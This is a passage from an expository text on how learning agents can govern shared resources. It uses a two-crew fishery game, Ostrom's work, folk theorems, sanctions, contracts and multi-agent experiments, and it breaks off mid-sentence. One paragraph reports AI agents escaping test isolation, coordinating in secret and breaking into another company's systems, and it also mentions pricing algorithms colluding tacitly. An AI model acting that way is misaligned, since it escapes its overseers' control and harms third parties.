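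The requirement of self-enforcement comes from Hurwicz and is applied here to the true game. The default equilibrium is the one the agents would play without any arrangement, and the modeller has to decide which one that is. In the fishery, permanent overfishing is a reasonable choice of default because several learning rules lead to it. The emphasis on durability comes from Ostrom, who was interested in institutions whose users keep complying for generations.

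The definition requires a gain for each agent because the total can rise while somebody loses. Suppose the second boat always restrains itself, while the first overfishes when the stock is plentiful and restrains itself when the stock is depleted. With δ = 0.9 and a plentiful stock at the start, the first boat gets about 27.6 and the second about 6.9. Under permanent overfishing each would get 11, so the total rises from 22 to 34.5 but the second boat is worse off. Ostrom points out that a group can adopt rules of this kind if its members' costs and benefits differ enough. New rules need only the support of a large enough coalition, which may impose losses on everyone else, and enforcement then costs more than it would if most people gained.

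### Applying the tests to the fishery

If the crews know the game, always restraining is self-enforcing at δ = 0.9, but only narrowly, since a crew gets 30 from restraint and 29.65 from a season of overfishing. A crew that believed the stock had more than about a 63 percent chance of surviving such a season, when the true chance is 50 percent, would overfish even if it was certain that the other crew would not.

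Both crews also gain, each by 19 if the stock starts plentiful and by 17 if it starts depleted. Ostrom compares such gains with the costs of devising and agreeing on rules, changing how people fish, and monitoring and maintaining the system over time. A gain of 19 is worth 1.9 a season for ever, so an arrangement that cost each crew 2 a season to run would not be worth having.

Whether the crews can reach restraint depends on how they learn. Crews that use fictitious play to choose between permanent policies, and start out thinking restraint unlikely, never try it. Ostrom suggests that people who do not yet trust one another begin with small changes, and the fishery example supports her. A crew that restrains itself for ever while the other overfishes loses about 9.2 compared with overfishing. If it tries restraint for one season and then gives up, it loses only 0.55, but a crew that compares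 only permanent policies will not consider this option. The trial is worth making if it has more than about a 3.4 percent chance of leading both crews to restrain themselves from the next season on.

Permanent restraint and the equilibrium in which the crews overfish only a depleted stock are worth the same starting from a plentiful stock, but they lead to different outcomes once crews make mistakes. Suppose that each crew independently overfishes a plentiful stock by mistake in one season out of a hundred, and makes no mistakes on a depleted one. A plentiful stock then has a 1 percent chance of running down each season. If the crews always restrain themselves apart from these mistakes, the stock recovers a season later, but if they overfish a depleted stock, the fishery lasts a hundred seasons on average and is then lost for good.

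Permanent restraint also withstands a change in the environment. Suppose a depleted stock that both crews leave alone recovers with probability r each season, rather than always. Waiting for it is still an equilibrium if r is at least 1/18. Below that, the fish return so slowly that a crew does better to take what is left. Ostrom found the same limit in the field, where people see little point in organizing once a resource is largely destroyed. They also see little point while it is abundant, so the time in which a group is likely to organize can be short.

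Cooperation is vulnerable to newcomers. Suppose somebody buys the second boat and always overfishes. If the first crew keeps restraining itself, its value from a plentiful stock falls to about 1.8. A policy that depends only on the stock prescribes the same action at a given stock level whether or not the partner has cheated, so the crews would need a policy that responds to past conduct. According to Ostrom, new settlers sometimes learn and accept an established group's rules, but they often disrupt the group by disputing what the rules mean.

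### Rules as part of the state

None of these policies involves a rule that anybody made. One could object that a stochastic game cannot represent rule-making, because its rules never change. Hurwicz similarly asked whether economic models could treat institutions as variables instead of as fixed.

Players in a stochastic game can change the rules if the state records which rule is in force. In a fishery with two crews, for example, the state could consist of the fish stock and a rule, either "open" or "quota". Each season the crews fish and vote, and the quota takes effect the next season if both vote for it. A modeller can also add actions for making proposals and for imposing sanctions, such as cutting a net. The transition function never changes, but it includes the procedure for changing the rule. That procedure could also be a variable in the state. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions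 for Autonomous AI*, recalls Ostrom's distinction between operational rules for everyday conduct, collective-choice rules for changing them, and constitutional rules about who has the authority to decide. The state can include all three kinds of rule.

The effect of a rule depends on how it is enforced. Suppose first that once both crews have voted for the quota, a lock on the fishing gear makes overfishing impossible. The transition function then enforces the rule, so the quota does not depend on the crews' obedience. If both crews vote for the lock, a plentiful stock is worth 30 to each. But permanent overfishing, with neither crew ever voting for the lock, is still an equilibrium, because neither can change anything by voting alone. If one vote were enough, this would no longer be an equilibrium, because a crew that voted alone for the lock would get 26.65 instead of 11, even if the other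 crew overfished in the meantime.

Hurwicz mentions real devices of this kind, such as spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit, though he considers them perhaps the least important means of enforcement. These devices are automatic only if nobody can tamper with them. If a crew can break the lock, breaking it is a move in the true game, so someone has to guard it.

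Now suppose the quota is only a notice on the harbour wall. The notice doesn't change the fish or the payoffs, so it can matter only if the crews' policies depend on it. In one equilibrium, the crews vote for the notice and restrain themselves once it is up. In another, they overfish whether or not it is up. Most laws resemble the notice more than the lock. Myerson's example is a constitution written on parchment in a museum. Anybody could write different rules on a bigger piece of parchment and act on them. This would be treason because other people expect one another to uphold the first document.

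Myerson also proposes a formal condition for a rule to hold. Hurwicz had suggested a stronger one: for each illegal strategy, there must be a legal strategy that does better whatever the other players do. Myerson requires only that a player's best responses be legal when the player expects everyone else to obey the law. A law of permanent restraint in the fishery meets Myerson's condition, since 30 is more than 29.65. It fails Hurwicz's, because overfishing is the better reply to a crew that always overfishes. A custom of permanent overfishing also meets Myerson's condition. He considers it a merit of his definition that more than one rule can satisfy it, because this leaves room for tradition and shared ideas of legitimacy to determine which rules a society has.

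The objection fails for any rule the modeller has listed in advance, but it still has some force for rules nobody has thought of yet. A modeller could let the state record any notice of 100 characters, but with 26 letters and a space there are more than 10¹⁴³ possible notices, far too many for a crew to learn by trial what happens under each one. The model can represent a choice among rules, but it is little help in explaining how people invent them.

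### Design from outside

Most work on getting learning agents to cooperate gives the task to somebody else. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, added a planner to games between two learners. The planner sees what the learners do and can add to or subtract from their rewards, with the aim of raising the total of their original payoffs. It chooses these payments by predicting how they will change each learner's next update. The learners started out cooperating with probability 1/4 and played 4,000 rounds. The researchers then switched the planner off for another 4,000. The table gives the probability of mutual cooperation at the end, averaged over ten runs:

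| | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No planner** | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| **With the planner** | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| **After the planner is switched off** | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |

The planner works in all three games, and the incentives it must provide become small. In the prisoner's dilemma it begins by rewarding cooperation and later switches to punishing defection, which requires few penalties once defection is rare. But when the planner is removed, cooperation lasts only in the stag hunt, where it is an equilibrium without added incentives. The learners in that game needed the planner only to reach cooperation. The fishery may be similar at δ = 0.9, since the choice between permanent restraint and permanent overfishing is also a stag hunt. At δ = 0.6, restraint is not an equilibrium, so the planner would have to stay permanently to maintain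 it.

An outsider can also remove actions instead of paying for them. *Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems* (Oesterle, 2024) studies a governor that does this, with Braess's paradox as the model case, in which closing a road speeds up traffic for everyone. Unlike a planner who pays, such a governor doesn't need enough money or the knowledge that different agents respond to money in similar ways. In the fishery, the governor would forbid overfishing and each crew would get 30. This rule removes the same action as the lock on the gear, but an outsider controls it.

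Oesterle argues that agents in simple models cannot escape a social dilemma without external support, because they cannot punish defection later or bind themselves to an agreement. This is true of a prisoner's dilemma played once, but not of the fishery, where the prospect of a depleted stock is enough to keep patient crews from overfishing.

Letting people vote on the rules brings outside design closer to self-governance. In *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had groups of four people play an investment game for money. In each of ten rounds, players could put coins into a common fund, which was multiplied by 1.6 and then divided among them by a mechanism. If the mechanism splits the fund equally, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin they put in, so each would rather let the others contribute. The researchers trained neural networks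 to imitate how people play and vote, then trained a mechanism to win the votes of these simulated players.

Real players then tried the trained mechanism and a rival and voted for one of them. The trained mechanism won 66.2 percent of the votes against equal shares, 60.8 percent against paying players in proportion to what they put in, and 54.5 percent against its closest rival, which paid players according to the fraction of their own coins they had contributed. The trained mechanism was similar to this last rival but returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half of what they had. In effect, people voted for a system that punished free riders, but they could not propose or amend a mechanism. The experimenters made the payments, so the enforcer's honesty was not in question.

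In the field, outsiders do not always manage a shared resource better than its users do. Ostrom reports Wai Fung Lam's analysis of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal, some run by farmers and some by a government agency. The farmers' systems were in better condition, supplied more water and grew more food, even though many of the government's systems had more advanced engineering. Lam controlled for differences such as terrain and size, but the systems were not randomly assigned to farmers or officials, so other differences may explain part of the gap. Ostrom still sees a role for governments, which can supply information, provide a place to settle disputes and support local monitors.

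A government that does these things is responding to the group and has interests of its own, so by Hurwicz's reasoning it belongs in the game as another agent. A group need not live in isolation to meet the condition that no outsider can alter the game, as long as the modeller includes everyone who can alter it.

### Equilibrium without government

The working definition is broader than the concept Ostrom and Tarko have in mind, in which people make their own rules and can change them. Two crews who restrain themselves out of habit, and who have never held a meeting or a vote, could in principle pass all four tests, though it would be odd to say that they govern themselves. The definition describes the problem that self-governing groups solve, but does not require them to solve it by making rules. To capture the narrower concept, a modeller would have to add that the policies use the actions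 for proposing and voting, and that every agent subject to a rule has some influence over it.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, go further and use "cooperation" for the process by which a society selects good equilibria and moves away from bad ones. They do not require this process ever to settle, which fits a world whose participants keep changing. But there must still be arrangements to select, and one that is not self-enforcing will not last long enough to matter.

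An arrangement can also pass the tests and still be unfair. If the crews could pay each other, they could split the 60 that permanent restraint produces into 48 for one and 12 for the other, and both would still have more than the 11 each gets by default. Ostrom found that people tend to cheat when they come to see a system's burdens as greater than its benefits and cannot get it changed, and that others then follow. Unfairness can therefore make an arrangement less durable, though it does not necessarily do so.

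### Harm to outsiders

The payoffs on a plentiful stock could also describe two competing shops. If both charge a high price, each earns 3. If one undercuts the other, it earns 4 and its rival earns 1. If both charge a low price, each earns 2. Cooperation meant restraint for the fishing crews, but for the shops it means forming a cartel. Suppose high prices cost the buyers 3 a season. The shops together earn 2 more than they would at low prices, so shops and buyers as a whole are worse off by 1, even though the shops may have solved their own problem of self-governance perfectly.

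Software can arrive at such an outcome without anyone planning it. Trivedi and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Calvano and co-authors in which pricing algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating explicitly. Törnberg describes a July 2026 case in which AI agents that OpenAI was supposed to be testing in isolation found a way to communicate, developed shared conventions and divided up tasks, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

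The modeller can account for the harm to buyers by adding them to the list of agents. The cartel then fails the test that each agent must gain, because the buyers do worse than they would under low prices. The result therefore depends on who is on the list, and the members of a cartel have no reason to include their customers. Listing the buyers also doesn't protect them unless they have actions that affect the sellers, such as buying elsewhere or complaining to a competition authority.

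For groups whose activities affect others, Ostrom proposes placing small organizations within larger ones that can deal with the conflicts between them. An authority over a cartel, unlike one that supports a fishery, has to make the arrangement harder to sustain by giving each shop a reason to undercut the other or report it.

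## How agents can enforce cooperation without an outside authority

A group without an outside authority has to rely on its own members to punish those who break its arrangements. In the fishery, patient crews need no punishment beyond the damage to the stock, but less patient crews do. At δ = 1/2, permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − 1/2) = 6 to each crew from a plentiful stock. If one crew overfishes for a single season and the other never reacts, the first crew gets 4 at once. The stock is then equally likely to be plentiful, which is worth 6, or depleted, which is worth 3. Overfishing therefore brings 4 + 1/2 × 4.5 = 6.25, which is more than 6, so always restraining is not an equilibrium.

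### Punishment that depends on the past

Under a trigger strategy, an agent cooperates until somebody defects and then punishes. In the simplest version for the fishery, both crews restrain themselves until one overfishes, then both overfish forever. At δ = 1/2, permanent overfishing is worth 3 from a plentiful stock and 2 from a depleted one, which average 2.5. A crew that overfishes now gets 4 + 1/2 × 2.5 = 5.25, less than the 6 it gets from continued restraint, so neither crew overfishes. The threat is credible because permanent overfishing is itself an equilibrium.

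For other discount factors, the trigger strategy is an equilibrium if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ · (3 − δ)/(2(1 − δ))

The left-hand side is the value of permanent restraint, and the last term is the discounted value of permanent overfishing, averaged over the two possible stocks. The condition simplifies to δ² + 5δ − 2 ≥ 0, which holds when δ is at least about 0.37. Permanent overfishing is the harshest possible threat, because a crew can always guarantee itself that value by overfishing. So if δ is below about 0.37, no equilibrium keeps both crews restrained for ever.

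Permanent punishment works poorly because people make mistakes. If each crew overfishes by accident in one season out of a hundred, the first accident comes after about fifty seasons on average, and it ends restraint for good. Under a milder rule, both crews overfish for one season after an offence and then return to restraint, starting the punishment again if either crew deviates. At δ = 1/2, an offence then brings 5.5, still less than 6. The season of punishment always leaves the stock depleted, so the crews must also spend a season in port while it recovers. An accident therefore leads to two poor seasons rather than a permanent end to restraint.

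| Policy of both crews | Lowest δ at which it is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| **Always restrain** | 0.67 |
| **Restrain if plentiful, overfish if depleted** | 0.50 |
| **Restrain, but punish an offence for one season** | 0.38 |
| **Restrain, but punish an offence for ever** | 0.37 |

The policy in the second row also punishes overfishing, though it does not depend on history. It punishes an overfisher only if the stock runs down, which happens half the time, whereas the trigger strategies punish every offence.

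For repeated games with a single state, *Test-then-Punish* (2026) gives a formula for how patient agents must be. The trigger strategy is an equilibrium when δ is at least (b − v)/(b − w) for every agent, where v is the agent's payoff per round from cooperating, b is the most it can get in one round and w is its payoff under punishment. If the fish stock could never run down, these payoffs would be 3, 4 and 2, and the crews would need a δ of at least 1/2. Because the stock can run down, they need only 0.37, since an offender loses the other crew's restraint and may also lose the stock.

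### The folk theorem

Trigger strategies can support much more than permanent restraint. For repeated games, the folk theorem is roughly that sufficiently patient agents can sustain any feasible payoffs that give each agent more than it could guarantee itself against the worst the others can do. Feasible payoffs are those that some joint plan would produce. Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, extended the result to games with changing states. The theorem has four conditions:

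- δ is close enough to 1.
- Every agent observes the state and all past actions.
- The long-run average payoffs that are feasible, and the average each agent can guarantee itself, do not depend on the starting state.
- The set of feasible payoffs has full dimension, which with two agents means that it covers an area and is not just a line.

The last condition is needed because punishing an offender as harshly as possible may hurt the punishers, so they need a reason to go through with it. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025), which looks for strategies that remain in equilibrium as agents become more patient, follows the usual design, in which the other agents first hold the offender to the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever they do, then reward everyone who carried out the punishment. If all agents' payoffs always rose and fell together, they could not reward the punishers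 without also rewarding the offender.

The fishery meets the conditions on its payoffs. Whether the stock starts out plentiful or depleted, a crew can guarantee itself a long-run average of 1 a season but no more, because the other crew can always keep the stock depleted. The best plan gives each crew 3, and many plans in between give the crews unequal averages. Suppose only the first crew overfishes when the stock is plentiful, and both stay in port when it is depleted. The stock is then plentiful in two seasons out of three, so the first crew averages 2.67 and the second 0.67. The second crew would not accept this, because it can guarantee itself 1. But if the crews follow this plan four-fifths of the time and both restrain themselves the rest of the time, they average about 2.73 and 1.13. By the folk theorem, these averages are an equilibrium outcome if the crews are patient enough, as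 are 3 each and 1.1 each.

Because the theorem allows all these outcomes, it cannot predict which one will occur. It rules out only averages that no plan can produce and averages that leave a crew below its guarantee. If one village conserves its fish, a second ruins its stock and a third lets one family take most of the catch, all three are consistent with the theorem. The same threats that protect the fish can also enforce a custom that helps nobody. Explaining why the villages differ would require other information, such as how each village's customs began or how its members learned.

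The theorem still shows that cooperation is possible without an outside authority if the conditions hold.

### What happens when a condition fails

The simplest reason cooperation fails is impatience. At δ = 0.3, a crew gets about 4.29 from permanent restraint and about 4.58 from overfishing, even if the other crew responds as harshly as it can.

The discount factor δ measures patience per stage, so it can be close to 1 because agents care about the distant future or only because they act often. If the crews decided every day instead of every year, a discount factor of 1/2 a year would become about 0.998 a day, but the stock would take many more stages to recover because it would recover no faster in calendar time. The usual folk theorems let δ approach 1 while the probability of a change of state per stage stays fixed. Pęski and Wiseman (2015), in *A folk theorem for stochastic games with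 infrequent state changes*, studied the case in which stages get shorter while discounting and changes of state keep the same pace in real time. They proved a separate folk theorem for this case, with its own definition of feasible payoffs.

The condition about the starting state excludes many games with irreversible moves. Suppose a crew could sink the other boat and then catch 4 a season alone for ever. Nobody would be left to punish it, and 4 is more than the 3 it gets from mutual restraint, so greater patience would make the attack more tempting. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009), in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring*, point out that any one-shot game can be written as the first stage of a stochastic game that then moves permanently to a final state. A prisoner's dilemma written this way has no later stage in which to punish defection, so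 both prisoners defect however patient they are.

Fudenberg and Yamamoto's theorem requires that no single agent can prevent the game from reaching any state. The fishery meets Dutta's weaker condition but not this one, because one crew can keep a depleted stock from recovering. Even if a depleted stock could never recover, the permanent trigger strategy would still sustain cooperation for δ above 0.37 if the stock started out plentiful, since its punishment doesn't rely on recovery. However, the crews would lose the general guarantee, and with it the option of a short punishment that leaves the fishery intact.

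Agents also need to know the current state. Renault and Ziliotto constructed a game in which two agents see each other's actions and know their current payoffs, but receive only a public signal about the state. In one version, with payoffs between 0 and 1, each agent's equilibrium payoff lies between 0.25 and 0.35 for some discount factors and between 0.65 and 0.75 for others. Both sets include discount factors arbitrarily close to 1, so knowing that the agents are extremely patient doesn't determine which range their payoffs fall in.

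### Monitoring

A crew cannot respond to an offence it does not know about. Suppose the crews see only the stock, and their catches vary too much for either to work out what the other did. If both are supposed to restrain themselves, a depleted stock proves that somebody overfished, but half of all offences don't deplete the stock and so go undetected. The harshest possible rule is now for both crews to overfish for ever once the stock is depleted. The patience they need to cooperate rises from 0.37 to 0.5.

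If stocks sometimes collapse for natural reasons, the crews will also punish each other when nobody has done anything wrong. If a natural collapse happens in one season out of ten, permanent punishment would end restraint after ten seasons on average. The crews cannot ignore collapses, because overfishing would then go unpunished. They have to punish for long enough to deter overfishing, even though most of the punishment falls on crews that followed the rule.

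The crews also can't tell from the fish stock which of them overfished, because it is equally likely to run down either way, so they can only punish both at once. Fudenberg and Yamamoto's folk theorem avoids this problem by requiring that the probabilities of what everyone observes depend on which agent departs from the plan. Over many stages, agents can then identify the offender and punish only that one.

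In *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games*, Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues (2009) proved a similar theorem in which the next state is evidence of what agents chose. In one of their examples, two agents each have a state in which they alone choose. The agent choosing can give 1 to each of them, or give itself nothing and the other 3. Neither sees the other's choice. If both choices lead to the same odds for the next state, neither agent can detect whether the other was generous, so both always give 1 to each. If the odds differ even slightly, sufficiently patient agents can sustain generosity and average close to 1.5 each, because they can punish each other after a suspicious run of state changes.

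### Who pays to punish

Overfishing is a crude punishment because it harms the punisher and, in a larger fishery, uninvolved crews. A sanction aimed at the offender does less damage but raises the question of who will carry it out. Ostrom's account of the commons describes this dilemma over punishment, which economists call second-order free riding.

Suppose that either crew can cut the other's net, which lowers its own payoff by 0.2 and the other's by 0.6. Both crews restrain themselves, except that if one overfishes, the other cuts its net the next season. At δ = 1/2, overfishing then yields 5.95, just below the 6 from permanent restraint. But if restraint would resume whether or not the net is cut, the wronged crew is 0.2 better off leaving it alone. It will therefore not cut the net, and the other crew has no reason to fear that it will.

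The rule can work if failing to punish also has a consequence. Suppose both crews overfish forever if the wronged crew leaves the net alone. When the stock is plentiful, the wronged crew then gets 5.8 by punishing and at most 5.25 by not punishing. When the stock is depleted, the figures are 2.8 and 2. The wronged crew therefore cuts the net, even though it loses something by doing so and repairs nothing.

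If the wronged crew fails to cut the net, however, both crews would be better off agreeing to forget the matter than overfishing for ever. If they expect to reach such an agreement, the threat of overfishing no longer gives the wronged crew a reason to punish. The definition of equilibrium still allows this kind of threat, because it only considers whether one player would gain by changing its plan alone, and forgiveness requires both crews to agree. Communication therefore helps groups settle on a plan but also makes it easier for them to agree not to punish.

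### Learning to enforce a rule

Learning agents have to discover how to punish, whom to punish and what counts as an offence. Researchers have studied these problems in simulated grid worlds where agents move around, see their surroundings as an image and have no built-in action for obeying a rule.

In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) gave their agents the rules and studied enforcement. In each 1,000-step episode, eight learners from a population of 12 foraged for berries of 24 colours. Berries were worth 4 points each, but one colour was poisonous, and 100 steps after eating it an agent began to get only 1 point per berry. Because of this delay, agents that had no rule never learned to avoid the poison.

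In a second set of populations, eating the poisonous berry was taboo. The other agents saw an agent that ate one change colour, and they could fire a beam at it. The punisher lost 20 points for firing, and the target lost 35 if hit. If the target had broken the taboo, the punisher also received 35 points, for a net gain of 15. A third set had the same taboo and a "silly rule", a taboo on a harmless colour.

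The agents first learned not to fire at the innocent, then to hit offenders, and finally to avoid the forbidden berries. Populations that also had the silly rule broke more taboos at the start, as expected with twice as many forbidden colours. Later they ate fewer forbidden berries in total and spent less time poisoned than populations with only the useful rule, because the extra offences had given them more practice at punishing and more experience of being punished. Some populations with only the useful rule also relapsed into firing at innocent agents, but none with the silly rule did.

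The gain in total points was temporary. It was clearest in the third and fourth tenths of training, where it remained statistically significant after a correction for testing ten periods. By the end of training, the silly rule brought no advantage in points, perhaps because enforcing a useless taboo kept losing players points. The gain tended to be larger when there were more players or the poison was harder to identify, but not consistently.

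Second-order free riding does not arise in this experiment, because the environment rewards each correct punishment. Where no taboo existed, firing only lost the punisher points, and the agents gave it up fastest. The experiment is therefore evidence about how agents learn to enforce a rule when they are rewarded for doing so. It does not address where that reward would come from in a group with no outside authority.

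### Learning what the rule is

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) let the rule itself emerge in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. Each agent saw who punished whom and in what circumstances, and used this information to train a neural network classifier to predict whether the group would disapprove of a given behaviour. The agent received a small internal reward for punishing behaviour classified as disapproved of, and a penalty for punishing anything else. The agents did not share rewards or policies.

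In one of the two games, agents could plant berries of three colours, and each colour grew faster the more of it there was. The group did best by planting a single colour, but half the agents preferred red berries and half green, and all of them preferred eating to planting. Over 20 runs, groups with the classifier came closer to planting one colour and collected more reward than groups of ordinary learners. The second game, in which agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up, gave a similar result over ten runs. With the classifier, agents punished about as often in the first game and more often in the second, so the improvement came from whom they punished.

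The classifier tends to amplify whatever pattern of punishment appears early by chance. Some groups settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred, because early on they happened to plant blue and punish those who did not. The folk theorem allows such outcomes, and these groups reached them through learning.

When each agent learned only from the punishments it saw itself, the group did better than ordinary learners but worse than with public records. When the classifiers kept learning throughout training instead of stopping at a fixed point, returns rose quickly and then fell. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest, but could not establish, that successful enforcement removed the examples of bad behaviour that the classifiers learned from, so they stopped recognising such behaviour.

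These agents punish because their designers gave them a built-in motivation to punish as the group does, even though the environment doesn't reward them for it. In a group of agents from several designers, one designer could leave that motivation out. That designer's agent would benefit from the orderly environment while others spent time enforcing the rules, unless the group also punished agents that failed to punish.

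Sanctions also carry information about what the rules are, but an agent can get some of that information just by watching. In Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, agents assume that everyone else follows a shared set of norms while pursuing their own interests. When somebody passes up an easy gain, the likeliest explanation may be a norm against taking it. The agent revises its belief in each possible norm ν by Bayes' rule:

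P(ν | actions) ∝ P(actions | ν) · P(ν)

Here P(ν) is the agent's belief before seeing the actions. The agent calculates P(actions | ν) by planning as if it were in the other agent's position and bound by the norm.

For example, a newcomer to the fishery might think there is a 10 percent chance that a norm of restraint exists. Suppose crews would restrain themselves in 95 percent of seasons with the norm and in 50 percent without it. Each season of restraint multiplies the odds of the norm by 1.9, so five such seasons raise the newcomer's estimate to about 73 percent. One season of overfishing then multiplies the odds by 0.1, which lowers the estimate to about 22 percent.

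Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested the method in a world with orchards, a river that needed cleaning and 68 possible norms. In 13 runs of 300 steps, one learner watched three experienced agents who followed five of these norms. By the end it had found 83 percent of the real norms, but only 32 percent of the norms it was confident about were real. Some of its mistakes were near-duplicates of real norms, and others came from mistaking a fact about the world for a rule. For example, because the cleaner kept the river fairly clean, no agent ever moved around while it was badly polluted, and the learner concluded that doing so was forbidden. It was also slow to recognize a real duty to pay the cleaner, because the agent who owed the payment often failed to catch up with the cleaner.

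The method needed far less experience than learning by trial and error, which can take millions of steps. It also allowed some norms to survive as new agents replaced the original ones. A ban on taking too many apples lasted even when agents lived only 50 steps, but duties that applied to a single role died out even with lifespans of 600 steps. A new cleaner could learn its duties only from the one other cleaner, and agents often abandoned long tasks halfway. In another test, three agents who started with no norms converged on a shared set, but many of those norms were useless.

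These experiments include no sanctions. The agents follow a norm once they believe in it because they are designed to receive less reward for breaking it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan argue that designers can often build machines that are motivated to comply, and that sanctions matter when one cannot control the motives of others. Sanctions therefore matter for self-governance among agents with separate owners, since no single owner controls the motives of all the agents.

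### Contracts

Agents could avoid much of this if they could make binding promises before they start. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) adds such promises to a stochastic game. One agent proposes a contract, which specifies transfers of reward between agents for each state and joint action, and possibly a transfer on signing. If every agent accepts, the contract applies for the rest of the game, changing the rewards for actions without forbidding any. If any agent refuses, they play the original game.

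In one prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and its partner gets −3. Under a contract that makes a defector pay its partner 1.5, each gets −1.5 if only one defects. Cooperating is then better whatever the partner does. Both agents accept the contract because it raises their payoffs from −2 to −1.

Making a crew pay 1.5 for overfishing has the same effect in the fishery. At δ = 1/2, restraint is then the better choice on either stock, whatever the other crew does, so permanent overfishing is no longer an equilibrium. This is an advantage over trigger strategies, which make restraint possible but leave that equilibrium in place.

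Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if the proposer can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, every Markov perfect equilibrium of the game with contracts gives the highest possible total payoff. Nobody will sign for less than they would get without a contract, so the most the proposer can get is the highest possible total minus what the others would get without one. The proposer can get this amount by offering a contract that penalizes every departure from the best joint plan, so it has no reason to offer one that produces a smaller total.

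The proposer thus takes the entire gain. Suppose that δ = 1/2, the stock starts out plentiful, and the crews would overfish for ever without a contract. Each would then get 3, while restraint is worth 12 in total, so the proposer ends up with 9 and the other crew with 3. The other crew gains nothing, so strictly speaking the contract fails the requirement that self-governance should leave each agent better off. Giving both crews a turn to propose does not reliably solve the problem. Christoffersen and colleagues show that the total can then fall short of the maximum, because an agent may steer the game towards a state in which refusing the other's offer is worth more to it.

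The researchers tested contracts with two, four and eight learning agents in five games, running each setting five times. Each contract had one adjustable number, such as a payment for each piece of waste that an agent removes from a river. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents reached the best total reward in groups of every size. Ordinary learning did worse in the larger river-cleaning games, because agents had to judge contracts before they knew how anyone would behave under them. The researchers then split training into two phases. Agents first learned to act under randomly chosen contracts, then learned which contracts to propose and accept. With this change, contracts did at least as well as a single learner controlling every agent in nearly all the complex games.

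### Who enforces the promise

In *Get It in Writing*, an agent cannot refuse to pay because the payments are part of the reward function. Christoffersen and colleagues write that there is "no concept of 'breaking' a contract". In this respect a contract is like the lock on the fishing gear. In a real fishery, a court, a bank or a computer system that holds deposits would have to make the payments. If anyone can influence that institution or system, it belongs in the game as another agent. Whoever or whatever makes the payments would also have to track each crew's catch, since the size of the fish stock does not show which crew owes money.

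A comparison with gifts shows how much the result depends on this assumption. Christoffersen and colleagues also tested agents that could give away part of their reward at any time but could not commit to doing so. In the games where cooperation was difficult, these groups did much worse than groups with contracts. Once the other agent has cleaned the river, a gift only reduces the giver's reward, so a self-interested agent promises a gift and then doesn't give it, which leaves the other agent with no reason to clean.

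Payments can be self-enforcing if future cooperation depends on them. Suppose that a crew that overfishes owes the other crew 1.5 at the start of the next season, and that both crews overfish forever if it does not pay. At δ = 1/2, the debtor will pay if the stock has survived, because continued restraint is worth 6 and permanent overfishing is worth 3. If the stock has run down, restraint is worth 3 and overfishing is worth 2, so the debtor will not pay 1.5 to gain 1.

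A smaller debt of 0.8 works in both cases. By paying it, the debtor keeps 5.2 instead of 3 on a plentiful stock, and 2.2 instead of 2 on a depleted one. A crew that overfishes and then pays gets 5.85, which is less than the 6 it gets from restraint. The wronged crew also has a reason to collect, since it receives the money, whereas cutting a net would leave it worse off. But without an outside enforcer, a crew will only honour a debt up to the amount it expects to gain from the others' continued cooperation, and this amount falls as the stock shrinks.

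## Experiments in which groups make their own rules

Most of the learning agents described so far got their rules, or their motive for enforcing them, from a designer. In other experiments, the group chooses its own rules. Researchers ran such experiments with people long before they ran them with software.

### People in the laboratory

Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that covenants without the sword are only words. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) tested this idea with groups that shared a common-pool resource. Some groups could only talk, either once or repeatedly. Others could only sanction one another. A third set talked once and could then sanction one another repeatedly. Ostrom and colleagues concluded that self-governance is possible without an external enforcer. According to the paper, political theorists often assume that people will break promises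 when tempted unless an external agent enforces them.

A trigger strategy combines knowing what counts as an offence with being able to respond to it, and the three treatments separate the two. People who can only talk can agree on a limit, but they can't fine anyone who exceeds it. If they can fine each other but not talk, they have no agreed limit and may fine someone for conduct that person thought was acceptable.

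In many early commons experiments, groups had higher gross earnings when members could pay to punish each other. *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (2010), by Marco Janssen, Ostrom and two colleagues, used a resource that changed over time and space. People again paid to punish, but punishment raised the harvest only when they could also communicate.

### Learners with no way to make rules

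In 2017, Julien Perolat and colleagues studied reinforcement learners that could sanction one another but could not talk or vote. The agents gathered apples in a grid world, where apples grew back faster if more were nearby. An agent could also fire a beam that put another agent out of play for a while.

Learning went through three phases. At first the agents gathered so badly that the apples survived. Then they became efficient and stripped the trees. Later they learned to drive rivals away with the beam, which left fewer agents harvesting and let the apples recover. Where the layout made a patch of apples easy to guard, some agents kept it for themselves and others got little. The agents solved overuse by exclusion, so not all of them benefited from the recovery. The learners were simple by current standards, and the study is now mainly of historical interest.

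### A fishery whose agents write the laws

Large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text, can discuss a rule and write it down. In GovSim, which Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, these models share a fishery and talk between harvests. Later versions added elections, sanctions and reputations, but the experimenters still chose or limited the institutions.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let the agents write the laws themselves. In this version, GovSim-SelfGovern, five agents fish a lake for up to 12 rounds. The stock S changes according to

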